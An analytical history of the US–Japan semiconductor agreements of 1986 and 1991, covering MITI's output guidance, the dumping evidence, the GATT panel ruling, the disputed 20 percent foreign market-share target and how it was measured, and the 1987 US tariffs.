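MITI's second instrument was a quarterly forecast of supply and demand. It sent questionnaires to all the chip makers and major users, added information from foreign markets and research organizations, and submitted a draft to a committee of makers, users, academics and other experts before publishing the forecast. Formally, the forecast was a reference for planning. MITI assigned no quotas to individual companies, and Japanese antitrust law forbade the makers to agree on quantities among themselves. But MITI told the companies that it expected each of them to bring its production "almost in line" with the forecast.

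In February 1987 MITI lowered the forecast and asked the makers to cut production. Irwin puts the requested cut at 10 percent. A position paper that Japan gave the United States that April, which the GATT panel quotes, gives larger figures. Compared with the last quarter of 1986, output was to fall 23 percent in the first quarter of 1987 and 32 percent in the second. The figures may refer to different products or baselines. In March a MITI official publicly announced the second-quarter cut and called it "strong administrative guidance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Orders Microchip Cuts in Effort to Block U.S. Sanctions* (1987). Makers were to produce 111.8 million 256K DRAMs from April to June, a cut of 32 percent, and 21 percent fewer EPROMs.

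Japan was now trying to keep a promise about prices by restricting quantity. Irwin calls this an "antidumping VER", a voluntary export restraint that targets a price, and notes that it is harder to run than an ordinary one. Officials can enforce a quantity limit by counting the goods, but to reach a target price they must also guess how buyers will respond.

The Commerce Department calculated that at the end of February 1987 Japanese DRAMs were selling in other countries at 59.4 percent of fair value on average. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in price reduces the quantity buyers want by *e* percent. To bring the price up to fair value, suppliers as a group could then sell only

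0.594^*e*

times as much as before. If *e* is 0.25, they must cut sales by 12 percent. If it is 0.5 the cut is 23 percent, and if it is 1 the cut is 41 percent. MITI could not have known the right value in advance, and it changes as computer sales rise and fall. MITI also had no control over Korean or American makers, who could expand while the Japanese held back.

The makers seem to have taken the guidance seriously, at least after the first few months. Tech Monitor reported that Toshiba confirmed it had tied its output of one-megabit DRAMs to MITI quotas and held it 50 percent below its own plan for 1987. Hitachi also acknowledged following the guidelines. MITI denied setting any limits on one-megabit DRAMs. It had some leverage over the makers because every shipment needed a licence, and Irwin writes that delays could "unexpectedly arise" for firms that did not cooperate.

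American reactions were mixed. Micron thought a 10 percent cut was too small. The SIA accused MITI of creating "artificial shortages". This complaint baffled Irwin, because the industry had asked for higher prices, and buyers in a weak market purchase less when prices rise. Clyde Prestowitz, a former Commerce official on the other side of the debate, made the same point when he wrote that the United States had in effect asked Japan for "a government-led cartel".

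A stronger version of the SIA's complaint concerns MITI's production cuts. Under the American price floors, efficient makers could undercut the others, but GAO reported that MITI ordered uniform cuts for high-cost and low-cost producers alike. American negotiators had expected firms that could not make a profit to leave the market. The uniform cuts instead raised the price for everyone and left the excess factories in place, ready to produce again.

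### How the United States showed a breach

The SIA complained to the US Trade Representative in late October 1986 that dumping abroad was continuing, and proposed retaliation. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials were reluctant to call emergency consultations because failure could end the agreement. They raised the matter in ordinary consultations instead. MITI issued a directive against dumping, but prices in other countries stayed low. In January 1987 the administration gave Japan a deadline to show that it was enforcing the agreement.

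Japanese officials denied any dumping. Early in 1987, Japan offered to share its data with the United States if the United States did the same, to dispel the allegations. The offer might have led to joint verification, but the agreement contained no procedure for it, and the Americans had been gathering their own evidence.

According to Irwin, in March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese chipmaker Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong for less than Oki's foreign market value. American trade officials then showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators.

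Because an invoice records an actual sale, MITI could not dismiss it as a faulty average, as it could a statistic, and could check it against its own licence records. But the purchases involved only one company's agents in one city, and the buyer had gone there to obtain a low price. They showed that Oki's chips were available below the American price floor and that MITI's system had not prevented this, but not how common such sales were or whether MITI knew of them.

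To gauge the scale of the problem, the administration relied on Commerce's analysis of Japanese prices in other countries, which found that DRAMs sold at an average of 59.4 percent of fair value and EPROMs at 63.6 percent. If Commerce compared prices with the same floors it used in America, part of the gap came from old cost data. With a two-quarter delay and costs falling by 10 percent a quarter, a price at 59.4 percent of the floor would be at about 73 percent of an up-to-date one. With costs falling by 20 percent a quarter, it would be at 93 percent. The slower rate is more plausible for a chip as mature as the 256K DRAM, so Japanese makers were probably still selling well below full cost, though by less than the published figure suggests.

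On 27 March President Reagan announced tariffs on Japanese goods over what he called Japan's "inability to enforce" the agreement (Reagan Library, 1987). The phrase fit, because MITI had collected the reports, lowered the threshold and ordered the cuts, but struggled to get companies and brokers to give up profitable sales.

### The finding of compliance, and the part played by demand

The administration eased the tariffs in June 1987 for partial compliance, and in early November it found that dumping of DRAMs and EPROMs in other countries had stopped. By then, the shortage had made the American price floors easy to comply with and had also removed much of the reason to dump abroad.

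The recovery began before the summer. By the end of March, Hitachi was already taking orders for chips it would not make until the fourth quarter, a company official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Eases Production Curb on Computer Chips* (June 1987). Personal computer sales were picking up just as MITI's cuts took effect. Some buyers ordered more than they needed from several suppliers, which made the shortage look worse than it was. In June MITI relaxed its guidelines, allowing 10 percent more 256K DRAMs and EPROMs and nearly 50 percent more one-megabit DRAMs.

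By a rough estimate, a return to the earlier level of Japanese production would have covered the predicted shortage of 256K DRAMs. If 111.8 million chips a quarter was a cut of 32 percent, the makers had earlier been producing about 164 million a quarter, or 55 million a month. After the 10 percent increase in June, the guideline stood at about 41 million a month. An analyst at the market research firm Dataquest predicted that world output would still fall short of demand by 5 to 6 million chips a month. A return to the old Japanese level would have added about 14 million a month, more than twice the shortfall. Actual output may not have dropped as far as the guideline. The Los Angeles Times put the fall for memory chips as a whole at 20 percent, and on that figure a return to the old level would have added between 6 and 7 million chips a month, still enough to close the gap.

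So rising demand alone probably did not end the dumping by the summer of 1987. Without the output cuts, supply would still have met or exceeded demand. By the end of the year, the makers also had their own reasons to limit output. In The Press' *Japanese rein in chip output* (1987), Japan's electronics industry association warned of the "boom and bust" of the chip business and advised producers to plan their output carefully. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the output guidance had an effect, but little evidence that the price reports and warnings would have worked without it.

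Even the rise in prices depended on whose figures one used. The table compares two price series for the 256K DRAM in Europe, both from the appendices to the GATT panel's report. The United States supplied the contract prices, from Dataquest, and Japan supplied the export prices. The contract price is the last one quoted each month.

| Month | Contract price in Europe | Japanese export price to Europe |
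|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | $1.88 | ¥285.7 |
| December 1986 | $2.30 | ¥285.7 |
| March 1987 | $1.90 | ¥279.5 |
| May 1987 | $2.15 | ¥257.4 |
| July 1987 | $2.50 | ¥244.5 |

From March to July the contract price rose by almost a third, while the Japanese export price fell by an eighth. The two series differed because Japan's covered selected products and left out freight, insurance and local selling costs. The European Community had a third set of prices, and the United States accused it of choosing the monthly figures inconsistently and getting some wrong. The panel decided that the data were unclear, though there was "some evidence" that export prices had risen. A year and a half after the signing, the parties still had no agreed record of the price of the most important chip.

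### The European complaint and the GATT ruling

The European Community complained in October 1986 and, after two rounds of consultations, asked for a panel in February 1987. It objected that two governments had agreed to raise the price of an essential component for buyers in countries that had not consented. Under Article VI of the GATT, an importing country may put duties on dumped goods that injure its industry. The Community argued that only the importing country could judge whether cheap chips did it more harm than good, and that Japan had taken this choice away. It also relied on Article XI, which forbids governments to restrict imports or exports by quotas, licences or "other measures", apart from duties, taxes and other charges.

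Others told the GATT panel about the effects. In Hong Kong, which bought about 30 percent of its integrated circuits from Japan, the price of a 64K DRAM rose from 50–65 cents in July 1986 to 70–90 cents a year later. In Singapore, buyers who used to wait four to six weeks for chips were waiting up to three months. Small assembly firms suffered most, because they had no long-term supply contracts and could not afford large stocks.

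Japan answered that its monitoring was "mere watching". It said that MITI's requests had no legal force, that MITI had never refused a licence because of a price, and that chipmakers avoided dumping because they had learned it was bad for business. It added that Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that companies obeyed every official request. Japan also argued that preventing dumping was in the spirit of Article VI, which condemns dumping that injures an industry.

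This defence was hard to reconcile with what Japan had told Washington. In its position paper of April 1987, written to head off the tariffs, Japan had taken credit for stricter export licensing and for using administrative guidance "to achieve production cutbacks". Japan had to show the United States that its measures worked, and the Community could quote that account against Japan's argument to the panel that the measures compelled nobody.

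The United States, which took part without being a defendant, argued that nobody had a right under the GATT to dump or to buy dumped goods. It said that Article VI dealt with duties imposed by importing countries and did not stop an exporting country from preventing below-cost sales. The agreement set no limits on quantity, and Japanese exports had grown since it took effect. The United States also pointed out that the Community had opened its own dumping investigations of Japanese DRAMs and EPROMs in 1987, alleging prices up to 30 percent below cost. It argued that European prices could not be both artificially high and far below cost.

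The panel reported in March 1988. It started from the wording of Article XI, which refers to "measures" and not to laws or regulations, so a measure did not have to be legally binding to fall under it. An earlier panel had already treated a ban on imports below a minimum price as a restriction, and the same reasoning applied to exports. Japan also could not easily argue that administrative guidance was only advice, because in a recent case about farm products it had defended its import limits by arguing that such guidance was an effective way for its government to control domestic supply.

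The panel accepted that not every government request is a restriction, since officials everywhere consult with companies. It therefore set two conditions for treating a non-binding measure as one. There had to be reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives or disincentives to comply, and the restriction had to depend essentially on what the government did. A measure that met both conditions differed from a legal order only in form.

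On incentives, the panel observed that by April 1987 at the latest the makers knew that their government had given the United States an undertaking, that Japan would suffer if they ignored it, and that MITI had the data to identify any company selling below cost. On the other condition, whether the mechanism depended on MITI, the panel looked at how the makers behaved when MITI put less pressure on them. From September 1986 to January 1987, with the agreement already in force, they produced and sold much as before. They changed course after MITI tightened the licensing, repeated its requests and revised its forecasts. Japan's statement that "the whole dumping prevention mechanism would collapse" if makers ignored MITI's concerns also supported the view that the mechanism depended on the ministry.

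The panel concluded that the requests, the compulsory price reports, the monitoring and the forecasts together formed "a coherent system" for restricting exports priced below cost, contrary to Article XI. The features that had made the monitoring more effective weakened Japan's legal defence, which would have been stronger if the ministry had collected the data without acting on them.

The panel ruled separately on the delays in issuing export licences, which had lasted up to three months. An earlier case had treated an import licence issued within five working days as automatic and therefore harmless. The panel applied the same standard to exports and found that Japan's delays were restrictions too, whatever their cause. It found no evidence that Japan had given American chips better access to its market than European ones.

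The GATT panel found that Article VI neither justified nor forbade an exporting country's action against dumping, so a country might still discourage dumping in ways that did not restrict exports. Because it had already found a breach of Article XI, the panel saw no need to decide whether Japan had discriminated by monitoring only some countries, had prevented companies from acting on commercial grounds, or had published too little about the system. It also did not rule on the conduct of the United States. Australia had wanted the panel to recommend ending the whole agreement, but the panel asked only that Japan bring its export measures into line with the GATT. *Japan—Trade in Semi-Conductors* (Porges 1989), a note by a lawyer in the US Trade Representative's office, reports that GATT member governments adopted the panel's report in May 1988.

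Japan could not use the agreement itself as an excuse, because under the text GATT circulated in 1986, both countries' GATT obligations remained unchanged. On antitrust, Porges cites November 1988 guidelines in which the US Justice Department wrote that it would probably not challenge an export restraint that clearly came from a foreign government's "decision and official action". Chipmakers worried about American antitrust law therefore had reason to describe the output cuts as official policy, even though the GATT gave their government reason to describe them as voluntary.

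### What Japan changed

On 10 November 1987, before the panel had finished, Japan separated licensing from price monitoring. Exporters now filed two documents, which went to different offices. One office checked the licence application for COCOM purposes only and did not learn what the other office thought of the price. Exporters still had to report their prices before the goods cleared customs, and MITI could still express concern about those prices.

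Japan told the GATT panel that it had made the change to correct some exporters' mistaken belief that MITI was delaying their licences because their prices were too low. The panel accepted that the new procedure dealt with the delays. But the exporters' belief had probably been useful to MITI. An exporter who fears that a low price will hold up a shipment for three months has a reason to raise the price, even if no official ever says so. The new procedure removed that reason.

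The reform did not end the larger violation, because the price reports, requests and forecasts continued. When the ruling came, the agreement with the United States still had more than three years to run. Irwin reports that Japan announced after the ruling that it would stop monitoring sales in third countries. In 1989, Japan agreed on minimum prices directly with the European Community.

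## The 20 percent target for foreign chips in Japan

Irwin points out that the 1991 renegotiation kept only the promise on access to Japan's market, and strengthened it. It was also the only promise with a headline number, a 20 percent foreign share of the market. Foreign firms' share of Japanese chip sales rose from 8.5 percent in the spring of 1986 to just over 20 percent at the end of 1992 and almost 30 percent at the end of 1995. This rise seems to support managed trade, but it had several possible causes besides the agreement. The two governments also never agreed on whether Japan had promised the 20 percent, and for five years they calculated the share differently.

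### The secret letter

In the side letter, which Irwin reprints in full, the Japanese government "recognizes" the American chip industry's "expectation" that foreign firms' sales will reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years. It "considers that this can be realized" and would welcome it. American officials could read this as a promise, since Japan had signed a letter that gave a number and a date and called them attainable. Japanese officials could answer that the expectation belonged to a private industry in another country and that Japan had merely taken note of it. The letter's next sentence supports the Japanese reading because it makes the outcome depend on competition, the foreign firms' sales efforts, Japanese buyers and both governments. Japan could therefore blame a shortfall on weak American sales efforts without contradicting the letter.

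The Americans were also relying on spoken assurances. In January 1994 Edward Lincoln, an adviser to the US ambassador in Tokyo, asked the former trade official Glen Fukushima what Japan had actually promised. Lincoln's note survives in a file of the ambassador's papers that opens with the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Your Request concerning MITI's Claimed Sales Data for Japanese Supercomputers* (1993). By Fukushima's account, MITI's negotiator Makoto Kuroda said repeatedly in 1986 that the ministry would "take care of the problem" of market share, but MITI balked at putting this in writing. The US Trade Representative's office (USTR) signed anyway, believing that Kuroda's assurances committed MITI to 20 percent. The account is secondhand, comes from the American side and was recorded eight years later, but it explains why USTR treated such a noncommittal letter as a commitment. The episode also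 had a lasting effect on MITI, which had become very wary, Lincoln wrote, of even hinting that it could change the market through administrative guidance.

The 20 percent target was a bargaining figure. Bartl traces it to a consultants' study that put the American share of the Japanese market at 24 to 40 percent if Japan had no barriers. According to Lincoln's note, the industry claimed 30 percent, but the American negotiator Michael Smith thought this too ambitious and told MITI "at least 20". Japanese chip makers remember it differently. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*, Japanese firms held 20 percent of the American market and the Americans wanted the same share in Japan. Irwin puts Japan's share of US chip consumption in 1984 at only 12.3 percent, so parity would not have justified the target. An American computer makers' association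 later called the number "arbitrary at its inception".

Irwin shows that the American trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, asked Japan's trade minister for 20 percent in Tokyo on 28 May 1986. Clyde Prestowitz was therefore wrong that American negotiators "could never actually ask for 20 percent" because their own free-market principles forbade it, but he was right that the administration did not want to be seen asking. In 1985 it had considered import targets for Japan and dropped the idea after the secretaries of state and defense objected. World trade rules were another reason for caution. The GATT's most-favored-nation principle requires that an advantage for one country's goods extend to every member's, and Kaufman argues in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that reserving a share for one nation would clearly violate it. Bartl says this is why the target covers "foreign" firms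 rather than only American ones.

The Financial Times printed parts of the secret letter before the negotiators had finished, and a Washington trade newsletter published the text in November 1988. Official secrecy still did harm. USTR withheld the letter from other US agencies, which made them suspicious, especially once market access became a ground for the 1987 tariffs. Irwin adds that the secrecy favored Japan, which could publicly deny having guaranteed anything, while the United States held Japan to a text that US officials could not make public. The secrecy also left unsettled how to measure the foreign share, because the two governments could hardly publish rules for measuring progress toward a target they would not acknowledge.

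### The offer that the American industry refused

Early in 1986, MITI reportedly made some members of the SIA an offer that would give American suppliers 20 percent of the purchases of Japan's five largest chip users by 1990. The SIA called the offer disingenuous because it would raise the American share of the whole market by only 4 percentage points, to about 13 percent.

The SIA's arithmetic is plausible. If the five users bought 9 percent of their chips from American firms, the same share as the market as a whole, going to 20 percent would add 11 points to the American share of their purchases. For the national share to rise by 4 points, the five would have to account for 4/11, or 36 percent, of all chip purchases. An Intel spokesman later told Bartl that more than half of Japan's chip consumption took place outside the large companies, much of it at subcontractors.

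Later events also support the SIA. Bartl reports that by mid-1989 Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi and Toshiba were buying 20 percent of their chips from foreign suppliers, while the foreign share of the whole market was only 12 or 13 percent. If these were the five users MITI had in mind, they reached roughly the level it had offered, and did so early, but this did about as little for the overall foreign share as the SIA had predicted.

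Yet the offer would have been much easier to monitor. It covered five large companies that had purchasing records and reasons to stay on good terms with MITI. The national share depended on a great many buyers, most of whom MITI knew less well, and on the size of the whole market, which nobody controlled. The SIA held out for this larger target and got it, but no particular company was responsible for meeting it.

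### Counting the share

The market share is foreign firms' chip sales in Japan divided by all chip sales in Japan. The 1986 agreement defined neither quantity. The side letter refers to sales by "foreign capital-affiliated companies", so whether a chip counted as foreign depended on who owned its maker, regardless of where it was made. Under that wording, chips that Texas Instruments made in Japan counted toward the target, and American firms could help to meet it without exporting anything.

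Chips that a company makes for its own machines caused more trouble. Irwin puts such in-house use at 25 percent of Japanese consumption. If Japan uses 100 chips and 11 are foreign, the foreign share is 11 percent. If 25 of the 100 are Japanese chips for in-house use, leaving them out of the calculation raises the foreign share to 11/75, or 14.7 percent, even though the number of foreign chips bought is the same.

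This matters for the original complaint because Irwin reports that, on the SIA's own numbers, foreign firms already had "nearly 20 percent" of the market before the agreement if one excluded in-house production, as the industry did when it measured the American market. But leaving out a quarter of consumption only raises the foreign share from 11 percent to about 15. Reaching 20 by exclusion alone would mean dropping 45 of the 100 chips, perhaps by also leaving out those that the big Japanese makers sold one another under reciprocal deals. The other way is to count more chips as foreign. If foreign companies in Japan used 5 chips that they made themselves, adding these to both the 11 foreign chips and the remaining total of 75 would give 16/80, or 20 percent. Irwin does not give the steps, so neither explanation is certain, but the second resembles how MITI later counted.

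Tech Monitor compared the two governments' results for the last quarter of 1990. The American figure was 13.2 percent, from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an organization that collects sales data from chip makers. MITI's figure was 19 percent. MITI surveyed chip users and included the chips that IBM made for the machines IBM Japan built and sold. Kaufman notes that trade statistics usually leave IBM out because it did not sell chips to others. If the sellers' data covered 100 chips, adding 7 IBM chips to both the foreign count and the total would raise the foreign share from 13.2 to 18.9 percent, so IBM and companies like it could account for the whole gap.

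Both methods are defensible. MITI was right that an IBM chip in a Japanese-built computer is a foreign company's chip used in Japan. But IBM Japan was buying from its parent, so, as the Americans argued, the purchase does not show whether Japanese companies would buy from foreigners. The market-access complaint concerned Japanese buyers, so the American measure fit it better. The same argument, however, should also apply to chips that Japanese companies made for their own use, which outsiders could not have supplied either. Leaving those out would have raised the starting foreign share.

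Even figures from one side could differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Using More Foreign Semiconductors* (1989) reports that a MITI official put the foreign share for the third quarter of 1989 at 12 percent, on sales of $569 million. Irwin gives 13.6 percent for the same quarter. Estimates of the whole market also varied. Bartl cites $19.1 billion for 1989, and the chairman of a Senate trade subcommittee used $23 billion. If the quarter's market is taken as a fourth of the annual total, the $569 million is 11.9 percent of the market using Bartl's figure and 9.9 percent using the chairman's.

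### The rules of 1991

The 1991 agreement moved the target into the public text and extended the deadline to the end of 1992. In exchange, the United States lifted the remaining $165 million of tariffs. The wording changed little. Japan again recognized the American industry's expectation, now of "more than 20 percent", and considered it achievable. The two governments added that these statements were "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor" on the foreign share.

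The disclaimer had little effect on how the Americans read the text. The SIA's chairman, Wilfred Corrigan, called it Japan's public recognition that the foreign share would rise to "a minimum of 20 percent". A few months later he said, "We're supposed to have 20% by year's end or dire things will happen." Some senators had read the 1986 letter the same way. At a Senate Finance subcommittee hearing in March 1991, the chairman, Max Baucus, said that Japan had "failed to live up to its commitments" (*Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, 1991).

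The measurement rules were a bigger change. According to Bartl, they set up a Data Collection Program through which foreign chip makers reported their Japanese sales directly to the US government. Washington used these reports for the numerator of the foreign market share, MITI calculated the total market for the denominator, and the two governments were to verify the data together. So each government supplied the figure its own companies knew best.

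The two governments did not agree on a single definition. Japan kept a second formula that also counted chips US companies made in Japan for their own use and chips Japanese companies made for sale under an American brand. But both governments now knew what each formula contained. A footnote in the text, reproduced in *Japan-United States* (1992), requires "consistent treatment of product valuations" in the numerator and denominator but postpones the method until the United States has written a manual. Inconsistent valuations would distort the share. Suppose a distributor adds a margin, so that makers report a chip at $90 and buyers report paying $100. If the numerator uses makers' prices and the denominator uses buyers' prices, a true share of 20 percent comes out as 18.

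The gap between the two counts narrowed from almost 6 points at the end of 1990 to about 2 in late 1991. By the end of 1995 it was 0.6 points, with the American count at 29.6 percent and the Japanese at 30.2, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Share of Japan Chip Market Sets Record*. For this reason, the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan wanted to keep the joint calculation, as its 1996 position paper shows. The joint calculation came closest, of all the monitoring under the two agreements, to producing facts that both governments accepted.

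The results were not final when they were published. Japan first reported a foreign share of 30.6 percent for the first quarter of 1996 and then revised it to 26.9 percent, according to Tech Monitor. In 1993, a revision of that size could have moved the share from above the 20 percent target to below it.

### From 8.5 percent to almost 30

In 1986 the two governments expected "gradual and steady" improvement but set no milestones for it. Rising from 8.5 percent to 20 percent at a constant rate over five years would have required a gain of almost 0.6 percentage points a quarter. At that rate, the foreign share would have been about 10 percent in the first quarter of 1987, 16 percent in the third quarter of 1989 and 19 percent in the first quarter of 1991. The actual shares were 9.0, 13.6 and 13.4 percent. The SIA was therefore right that progress was too slow, although half a year was a short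 time to judge a five-year goal. The administration had also begun preparing to retaliate well before the 9.0 percent figure was available.

After 1991, American officials treated each new figure almost as a verdict. When the foreign share slipped in the spring of 1993, the new trade representative, Mickey Kantor, was "extremely concerned", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Share of Japanese Semiconductor Market Slips* (1993). After another drop, he sought emergency talks, Tech Monitor reported. The share then recovered, and the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Met Goal on Foreign Chips in 4th Quarter* reported that American officials insisted Japan must sustain it. The newspaper later reported a series of records in *Foreign Share of Japan's Chip Market Rises* (1994) and *Kantor Hails Rise in Foreign Share of Computer Chip Sales in Japan*.

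| Quarter | Foreign share of Japan's chip market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 1986 | 8.5% | Irwin |
| First, 1987 | 9.0% | Irwin |
| Third, 1989 | 13.6% | Irwin |
| First, 1991 | 13.4% | Irwin |
| Fourth, 1991 | 14.4% | Bartl |
| Fourth, 1992 | 20.2% | Irwin |
| Second, 1993 | 19.2% | Los Angeles Times |
| Third, 1993 | 18.1% | Tech Monitor |
| Fourth, 1993 | just over 20% | Los Angeles Times |
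| Second, 1994 | 21.9% | Los Angeles Times |
| Fourth, 1994 | 23.7% | Los Angeles Times |
| Second, 1995 | 22.9% | Los Angeles Times |
| Fourth, 1995 | 29.6% | Los Angeles Times |
| First, 1996 | 26.9% (Japan's revised figure) | Tech Monitor |

The series has a break in 1991, when the method for calculating the share changed. When the SIA recalculated its older figures under the new rules, the share for the end of 1990 rose from 13.2 to 14.0 percent. The new method therefore explains perhaps one percentage point of the rise between early 1991 and late 1992, and very little of the rise over the decade.

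### Why the share rose

The simplest argument for crediting the agreement is that nothing else had raised the American share. Kaufman describes an SIA chart on which that share stayed near 10 percent for twenty years, despite changes in tariffs and exchange rates. Bartl cites an estimate by Kenneth Flamm that the share peaked at 40 percent in 1974, so the baseline is less solid than the chart suggests. Still, the share was flat for the decade before 1986 and then doubled.

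MITI surveyed companies' purchasing plans and urged them to buy more foreign chips. The surveys let each company know that MITI was tracking its purchases. By April 1992, 83 major users had given MITI "market access plans" that set out which chips they needed and how they bought them. In early 1991, Tech Monitor reported that the Japanese privately agreed that the foreign share would not have reached even 13.1 percent without the agreement. This is stronger evidence than the American industry's claim, repeated by Baucus, that almost all the progress was due to the target. Japan was resisting a renewal of the agreement at the time, so it had good reason to deny that the agreement had raised the share.

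American firms also tried harder, opening 60 sales, design and testing centers in Japan and forming joint ventures with Japanese companies. These investments were partly a result of the agreement. Bartl argues that it gave American firms the confidence to invest, and a sales office is more likely to succeed when the host government is pressing customers to deal with foreign suppliers. *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, credited the whole rise to this kind of private cooperation. Pressure on buyers alone would probably not have been enough, because Japanese buyers complained about late deliveries and about American firms that served customers at home first when chips were scarce.

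A recession could raise the foreign share by shrinking the total Japanese chip market. When the share jumped to 20 percent at the end of 1992, Tech Monitor explained that demand for American microprocessors had held up while demand for the chips used in Japanese consumer goods had slumped. It reported that the share was expected to fall back to about 16 percent once the market recovered. Irwin also mentions the weak Japanese economy.

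If foreign sales had stayed constant from the end of 1991, however, recession alone could have raised the foreign share from 14.4 to 20.2 percent only if Japanese firms' home sales had fallen by a third. According to figures in Parsons (1999), *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, the combined chip production of NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu fell by less than 2 percent from 1991 to 1992. That total includes exports, so it is only a rough check, but such a large fall in home sales would probably have shown up in it. By 1995 the same four companies were producing 56 percent more than in 1992, and the foreign share had risen further. Recession probably helped the share reach 20 percent in one quarter, and the end of the recession may explain the dip in 1993, but recession cannot explain the rise over the decade.

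Japanese buyers might also have come to need different chips. The total foreign share is the average of the foreign shares of each product, weighted by the product's share of the market. It can rise because foreign firms win more sales of individual products, or because the market shifts toward products where they already have a large share. Suppose microprocessors make up 10 percent of the market, and foreign firms supply 80 percent of them but only 5 percent of everything else. The total foreign share is 12.5 percent. If microprocessors grow to 15 percent of the market, it rises to 16.25 percent, even though no buyer has replaced a Japanese chip with a foreign one.

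The breakdowns by product do not support a change in the mix of products as the main cause of the rise in the foreign share. Irwin cites figures from the economists Fred Bergsten and Marcus Noland that give this explanation little support up to about 1992. Parsons reports that Flamm, in a 1996 study, attributed most of the gain to greater market penetration rather than to a shift toward American processors. This finding carries some weight because Flamm, according to Parsons, was also a critic of the agreement's effects on competition. The mix of products probably mattered more in the agreement's last years. The American Chamber of Commerce, which wanted the agreement renewed, conceded that part of the recent rise came from Japanese firms moving production of cheap goods abroad. The production that remained in Japan used more foreign chips.

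The target also counted all foreign firms, and American firms gained less than the total suggests. In mid-1991 they had about 13.7 percent of the Japanese market, out of a foreign share of 14.7 percent. Parsons puts them at roughly 85 percent of the foreign share in late 1992, or about 17 percent of the market. The Chamber gave their market share as 18 percent in March 1996, when the latest annual foreign share was 25 percent. These figures are rounded and come from different sources, but they suggest that American firms gained only about a point after 1992, while other foreign firms went from 3 percent of the market to 7. European firms had less than 1 percent in 1992, so the others were probably mostly Asian memory makers, above all Korean ones.

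The agreement therefore probably explains a good part of the rise up to 1992, when MITI was pressing buyers and American firms were investing in Japan to serve them. It explains much less of the record shares in 1994 and 1995, which the American government celebrated most.

### The end of the target

In 1990 the SIA described 20 percent as a threshold, after which market forces would take over "without further government targets". Once foreign firms reached that share, the association refused to give up targets, and some in the industry suggested a higher one. After the 1993 dispute, a MITI official said that the more the Americans complained about the decline, the more convinced Japan became that it should never negotiate such an arrangement again.

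Japan kept to this as the agreement neared its end in July 1996. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared in *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrangement* that the agreement had "completed its role". The United States wanted to renew it, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1996), but a foreign share of 25 percent made it hard to argue that Japan's market was still closed.

In August 1996 the two sides agreed on a much looser arrangement with no market-share target. The American and Japanese chip industries formed a council that firms from other countries could join, and the governments limited themselves to consultations. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, a later joint statement brought in Korea, the European Commission and then Taiwan. The parties meet regularly with the industry and support policies to expand world demand for chips, such as protecting intellectual property.

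## The 1987 tariffs as enforcement

The United States retaliated only once under the two agreements. On 17 April 1987 it put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Irwin describes this as the first such action against Japan since the war, and the largest. The administration tied $135 million of the total to dumping in third countries and $165 million to access to Japan's market. It lifted the tariffs tied to dumping within seven months and kept those tied to market access for four years.

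### From complaint to tariffs

In late October 1986, within two months of the signing, the SIA proposed retaliation to the US Trade Representative on behalf of American chip makers and complained in a letter of "outright violations by Japanese companies", the Los Angeles Times reported. Industry officials said they would ask Washington to scrap all or part of the agreement if the dumping did not stop at once.

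The two governments consulted every month that autumn and winter. At the end of January 1987, the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. Time's *Trade Face-Off* reports that the administration gave this warning in private. On 19 March the Senate voted 93–0 for a nonbinding resolution calling on the administration to force Japan to comply. The resolution did not explicitly ask for retaliation, and officials were already preparing the tariffs.

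The Economic Policy Council, a cabinet-level body, considered the matter on 26 March. According to Time, its members disagreed sharply about whether the agreement was worth having, but "reluctantly agreed" to retaliate. President Reagan announced the tariffs the next day. According to his statement at the Reagan Library, he kept the agreement in place because Japan had just announced several steps to improve its compliance. The tariffs took effect three weeks later, after a public comment period.

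Japan requested consultations under the GATT the same day. Its request, in GATT's *United States* (1987), calls the tariffs unilateral and discriminatory and cites Articles I and II, which require equal treatment of all members and hold tariffs to agreed ceilings. In June, Japan complained that the United States was delaying the talks. The United States blamed its officials' busy schedules, but GATT sources cited in Raghavan's *Disputes and Tensions Among Majors Reflected in Council* (1987) thought the delay suited the United States because the tariffs put pressure on Japan while they stayed in force. The WTO's *Participation in GATT Disputes (1948-1995)* lists no published panel report in the case, so no outside body ruled on whether Japan had broken its promises to the United States or whether the tariffs were a lawful response.

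### The evidence and the case for acting

The agreement was less than seven months old when Reagan announced the tariffs. He had fairly good evidence of dumping abroad from the Commerce Department's price averages and the Hong Kong invoices. The timing was harder to justify, because MITI had ordered its deepest output cuts for April to June, and the tariffs took effect just over two weeks into that quarter, before anyone could tell whether the cuts would work. The administration could answer that MITI had ordered the cuts only after the January warning, and that Japan might abandon them if the deadline passed without consequences.

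The case on market access was much weaker. The foreign share had barely moved, but the latest figure, showing a small rise, arrived after preparations for retaliation had begun. In a report dated two days before the tariffs took effect, GAO called it "problematic" to demonstrate either compliance or non-compliance with this promise, because the text set no target or specific steps for Japan to take. GAO also questioned whether MITI could influence what Japanese companies bought.

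The formal finding, Reagan's *Memorandum on Tariff Increases on Japanese Semiconductor Products* (1987), avoided this difficulty by applying a stricter test, based on whether foreign chip makers had access "equivalent to that enjoyed by Japanese firms". They still did not. Japan could have delivered the "gradual and steady" improvement described in the agreement for years without passing that test. The memorandum also treated Japan's vague promise about other countries as a commitment to prevent dumping there "through monitoring", which made Japan responsible for whether dumping occurred.

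The administration had political reasons to act on this evidence. Irwin writes that even agencies that had opposed the agreement came to favor strong measures, because they feared losing credibility with Congress if another agreement with Japan failed. The House and Senate were both working on trade bills that would make it harder for the president to forgo retaliation when a country broke a trade agreement. The United States also had to uphold an earlier threat. In June 1986 the American negotiator Michael Smith had told Japan that the cabinet was ready to retaliate if the talks failed, which Irwin thinks was a bluff.

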